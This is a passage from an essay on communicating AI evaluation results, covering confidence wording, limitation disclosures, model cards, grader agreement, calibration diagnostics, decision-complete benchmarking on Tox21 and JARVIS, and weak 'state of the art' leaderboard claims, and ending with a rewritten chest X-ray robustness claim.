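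Words can also express confidence. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers adjusted language models' explanations to reflect how confident the models were. Users' confidence in the answers then came closer to the models' own, and users got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The length of an explanation also influenced trust, so a developer who replaces a number with a paragraph may change readers' trust in ways unrelated to the uncertainty the paragraph describes.

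General warnings can backfire. In an experiment on image classification with mock-up AI advice, participants told to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions. Disclosing specific limitations looks more promising. In a study of AI support for diagnosing skin lesions, this was the only measure that reliably affected how well people's trust in individual cases matched the system's accuracy, possibly because users who know a specific limitation can tell which cases to check, while a general call for scepticism applies equally to all of them. The rural clinic, for example, could act on "Not tested on images from portable machines" but not on "Results may vary".

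*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) presents its results at three levels of detail. The simplest, an "AI Nutrition Label" meant to be quick to read, describes in plain language which helpful behaviours a model promotes and which harmful ones it avoids. A second view compares models, and a third gives the definitions, sources and validation status of each measure. A layperson can start with the label, and a specialist can check the measures behind it.

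However, a label that looks like a food label may encourage people to read a test result as a fixed property of the model. A yoghurt contains the same amount of sugar in every kitchen, but a model's error rate can change from one hospital to the next. To find out whether the label misleads people, researchers would have to test what they conclude from it, as well as whether they find it clear.

### Model cards and missing information

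A model card, an idea Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a short document that describes a model's behaviour, intended uses and limitations in a standard format. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) pointed out that no conclusive experiment had shown whether such information helps users, or which ones. The experiments on analogies and warnings suggest that people may read and understand a clear card without changing their decisions.

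A card also can't help if it leaves out the important parts. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers connected with the evaluation of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Caban checked whether the papers showed that different graders would judge the same answer in the same way, and found that 26 reported no measure of grader agreement that corrects for chance.

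Correcting for chance agreement matters because careless graders can agree most of the time. If two graders each pass 95% of answers at random, they will agree on about 90% of the answers, although their grades carry no information. A chance-corrected measure of their agreement would be close to zero.

Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the true share in the field may be lower. Five of the 55 also did no grading of their own. But the omission is easy to verify, and it affects benchmarks that many developers use. Caban wants documentation templates to require a measure of agreement, the threshold applied to it and the reason for choosing that measure. Readers could then at least see when a test is missing.

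### Warnings in the appendix

Researchers often state the limits of a score correctly but in a place where few people will look. The warning about overreliance on TopoGeoScore, for example, is in a submission checklist near the end of the paper. A more careful paper from November 2026 follows a similar pattern.

Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, test whether a language model's stated confidence is good enough for software to act on confident answers and pass the rest to a person. They warn that their diagnostic could create "a false sense of security", because good results in the tested categories don't guarantee reliability in other settings. That warning is in the third appendix, while a card describing the intended uses is in the first and a table of claims that the work does and does not support is in the seventh.

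The main text does contain some of this. Woo and colleagues write in the abstract that their tools are for evaluation "rather than safety certification", and they limit their claims again in the introduction. But the table is the clearest statement of what a reader may conclude. According to it, the results can be used to compare how well different models' confidence tracks their judged accuracy, but not to certify that any model is safe to deploy. The table takes up less than a page and could have appeared next to the results.

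A good average score can hide large errors. Of the models compared in one study, JiuZhang3.0-7B had the best average match between confidence and accuracy. On 54% of its predictions, it reported a confidence of about 50% and was right 49% of the time. On another 44%, it reported a confidence of about 98.5% but was right only 58% of the time. (A prediction counted as right if it agreed with the majority of three other language models.) The average understates this 40-point error because it includes the many predictions made at about 50% confidence, where the error was close to zero. Software that acted only on the confident answers would be wrong about 42% of the time.

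### Reporting which decisions a score supports

Woo and colleagues' table ties a score to the claims it can support. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, go further and tie it to a decision. Suppose two X-ray models have the same benchmark score, but only one is fit for the clinic. The score can't settle whether to buy either. Mansouri and Arai call a benchmark complete for a decision only if cases with identical evidence always require the same action. They want every report to name the decision, the share of cases the evidence already settles, and what it would take to settle the rest.

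One of Mansouri and Arai's examples is Tox21, a public collection of laboratory results on the toxicity of chemicals. The evidence was each compound's results on seven tests, and the decision depended on its result on an eighth. They grouped compounds that had the same seven results and report that the eighth result differed within 97.9% of the groups.

A single exception makes a group mixed, so this figure doesn't show how often a decision would be wrong. Following the majority in each group led to a wrong decision on only 1.19% of new compounds. But the seven tests added little. In the full collection, the best rule based on them still made about 85% as many errors as always giving the more common answer.

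They then tried a cautious rule, under which they decided on a compound immediately only if at least 50 earlier compounds had the same seven results and all of those had the same eighth result. Every other compound went to the laboratory for the eighth test. They used a similar rule on JARVIS, a collection of materials data, where the evidence was a predicted energy and the decision depended on the band gap, an electronic property. The last row of the table divides the remaining errors by the number of cases decided immediately, since direct measurements produced no errors.

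| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions when following the majority | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Cases the cautious rule decided immediately | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Wrong decisions after measuring the other cases | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Error rate among cases decided immediately | about 4% | about 5% |

Errors fell so sharply because more than 97% of the cases were sent for direct measurement. In Tox21, the rule's error rate on the few compounds it decided immediately was higher than the overall error rate from following the majority. The headline reduction in errors is therefore weak evidence for the rule itself.

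The cost figures are more useful than an accuracy score alone because a laboratory can compare them with its own prices. For Tox21, the extra measurements are worth making only if each one costs less than about 1.2% of the cost of a wrong decision. For JARVIS, the limit is about 21%.

Mansouri and Arai also use their method to choose the next measurement. In a test on 187 materials, adding a second calculation of the band gap settled 72% of the held-out cases, while adding a measurement similar to the original benchmark settled 15%. This is unsurprising, since the second calculation had a correlation of 0.98 with the property they wanted to know. But benchmark designers often add more tests of the kind they already have. For the rural clinic, a few hundred labelled X-rays from its own scanner would probably settle more than another public benchmark.

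### Evidence for "state of the art"

Even a claim about ranking can be stronger than its evidence. Researchers usually call the model with the best average score "state of the art." YongKyung Oh's *Position* (2026), unrelated to the certified robustness paper with the same short title, argues that readers also expect the lead to be meaningfully large, to hold on most tasks, and to remain when a few tasks are removed.

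Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points on one of ten tasks and loses to it by 1 point on each of the other nine. A's average is 0.3 points higher, so A ranks first. But it loses on 90% of the tasks, its lead is tiny compared with the variation between tasks, and removing the one task it wins reverses the order.

Oh checked for these three weaknesses on ten public leaderboards, comparing up to 20 of the best models on each in pairs. A comparison failed if the better-scoring model won on 60% of the tasks or fewer, if its lead was very small relative to the variation between tasks, or if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse the order. More than half of the comparisons failed overall, with the share ranging from 39% on a general knowledge test for language models to 75% on one of the forecasting leaderboards.

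The top models may still be good, and Oh accepts that an average can be enough for choosing one. But someone who uses the average to choose a model for chemistry tutoring may get one that leads because of its results in other subjects. Oh recommends phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark". He admits that readers may take "ranks first" as a claim of general superiority too, so he wants the share of tasks won and the size of the lead reported beside it.

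Oh's checks use only the benchmark's own tasks. A model can pass all three and still lose its lead on target data, and the checks don't show how accurate it will be on that data.

### When standards become checkboxes

People could come to treat any of these standards as a formality. A conference checklist prompted the warning about TopoGeoScore, but the warning does not appear in the paper's abstract. People also learn to aim for a threshold. The general knowledge test in Oh's study has 57 subjects, and a model must win 35 of them to pass the 60% mark. A developer whose model wins 34 has an obvious reason to keep adjusting it until it passes, even though a difference of one subject means almost nothing.

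Thresholds can look more scientific than they are. Caban proposes that agreement between graders should reach 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for judging safety and 0.80 for decisions about deployment, where 1 is perfect agreement. He also proposes a threshold of 0.70 for checking simulated users against real ones, and describes that figure as a round-number convention. He advises against relying on a benchmark for important decisions if its overall validity is 0.50 or less, but overall validity can't currently be calculated for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined.

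Meeting a threshold for agreement doesn't make the grades right either. Caban gives the example of software that checks an answer about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris". It will always accept an answer that says Paris is not the capital.

Reporting the number itself gives developers less reason to aim for a cut-off. Caban did this in his own survey, where he judged that 80% of the papers had missing, unsuitable or incomplete measures of agreement. When he and three language models checked this, their agreement was only 0.55, below his lowest threshold, so he published the range of their estimates, 61% to 84%, along with his own figure. Readers learn more from that range than from a note that the survey failed the test.

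Oh also doesn't want to require authors to pass his three checks. He suggests that reviewers ask whether a claim's wording matches the reported numbers. Authors would find this harder to satisfy by routine, but reviewers would need the time and knowledge to judge it. The FTC's order against Workado has the same strength and weakness, because it sets no minimum accuracy but demands evidence that someone has to assess. A hospital manager who can't assess that evidence may still be better off with a crude threshold than with none.

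### Rewriting one claim

Mahbub and Biswas's results on STAMP could easily become "STAMP identifies robust chest X-ray models" in a summary or a sales brochure. A more accurate version is:

Among 44 chest X-ray models, those with higher STAMP scores on one American collection tended to have higher AUROC on three of four other collections. The score does not show how accurate any of these models will be at a new hospital, so the hospital should test the model it chooses on its own labelled X-rays.

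The first sentence names the models and the change of data, so readers can see that nobody tested the score on skin photographs, for example. "Three of four" shows that there was an exception, the pneumonia collection. "Tended to" is vaguer than a rank correlation, but readers are less likely to mistake it for a percentage of right answers. A technical paper should give both the phrase and the correlation.

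The second sentence states what is unknown and what to do about it. This is probably the most important change for a buyer, because "robust" suggests that the testing is over. The instruction is also specific enough to follow, unlike a general warning to be careful.

The new version still doesn't mention that ordinary AUROC on the source data ranked the models about as well, which might change a developer's mind. If there is room for one more sentence, it should probably cover this. It could also help readers who don't know what a rank correlation is to mention that the model with the fourth-highest STAMP score came 24th on the Vietnamese collection.

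The rewritten claim is more than eight times as long as the original even without these additions, and a journalist or salesperson may shorten it again. It may also not change what buyers do. Researchers could test this by giving each version to a separate group of hospital buyers and counting how many ask for a local test before choosing a model.
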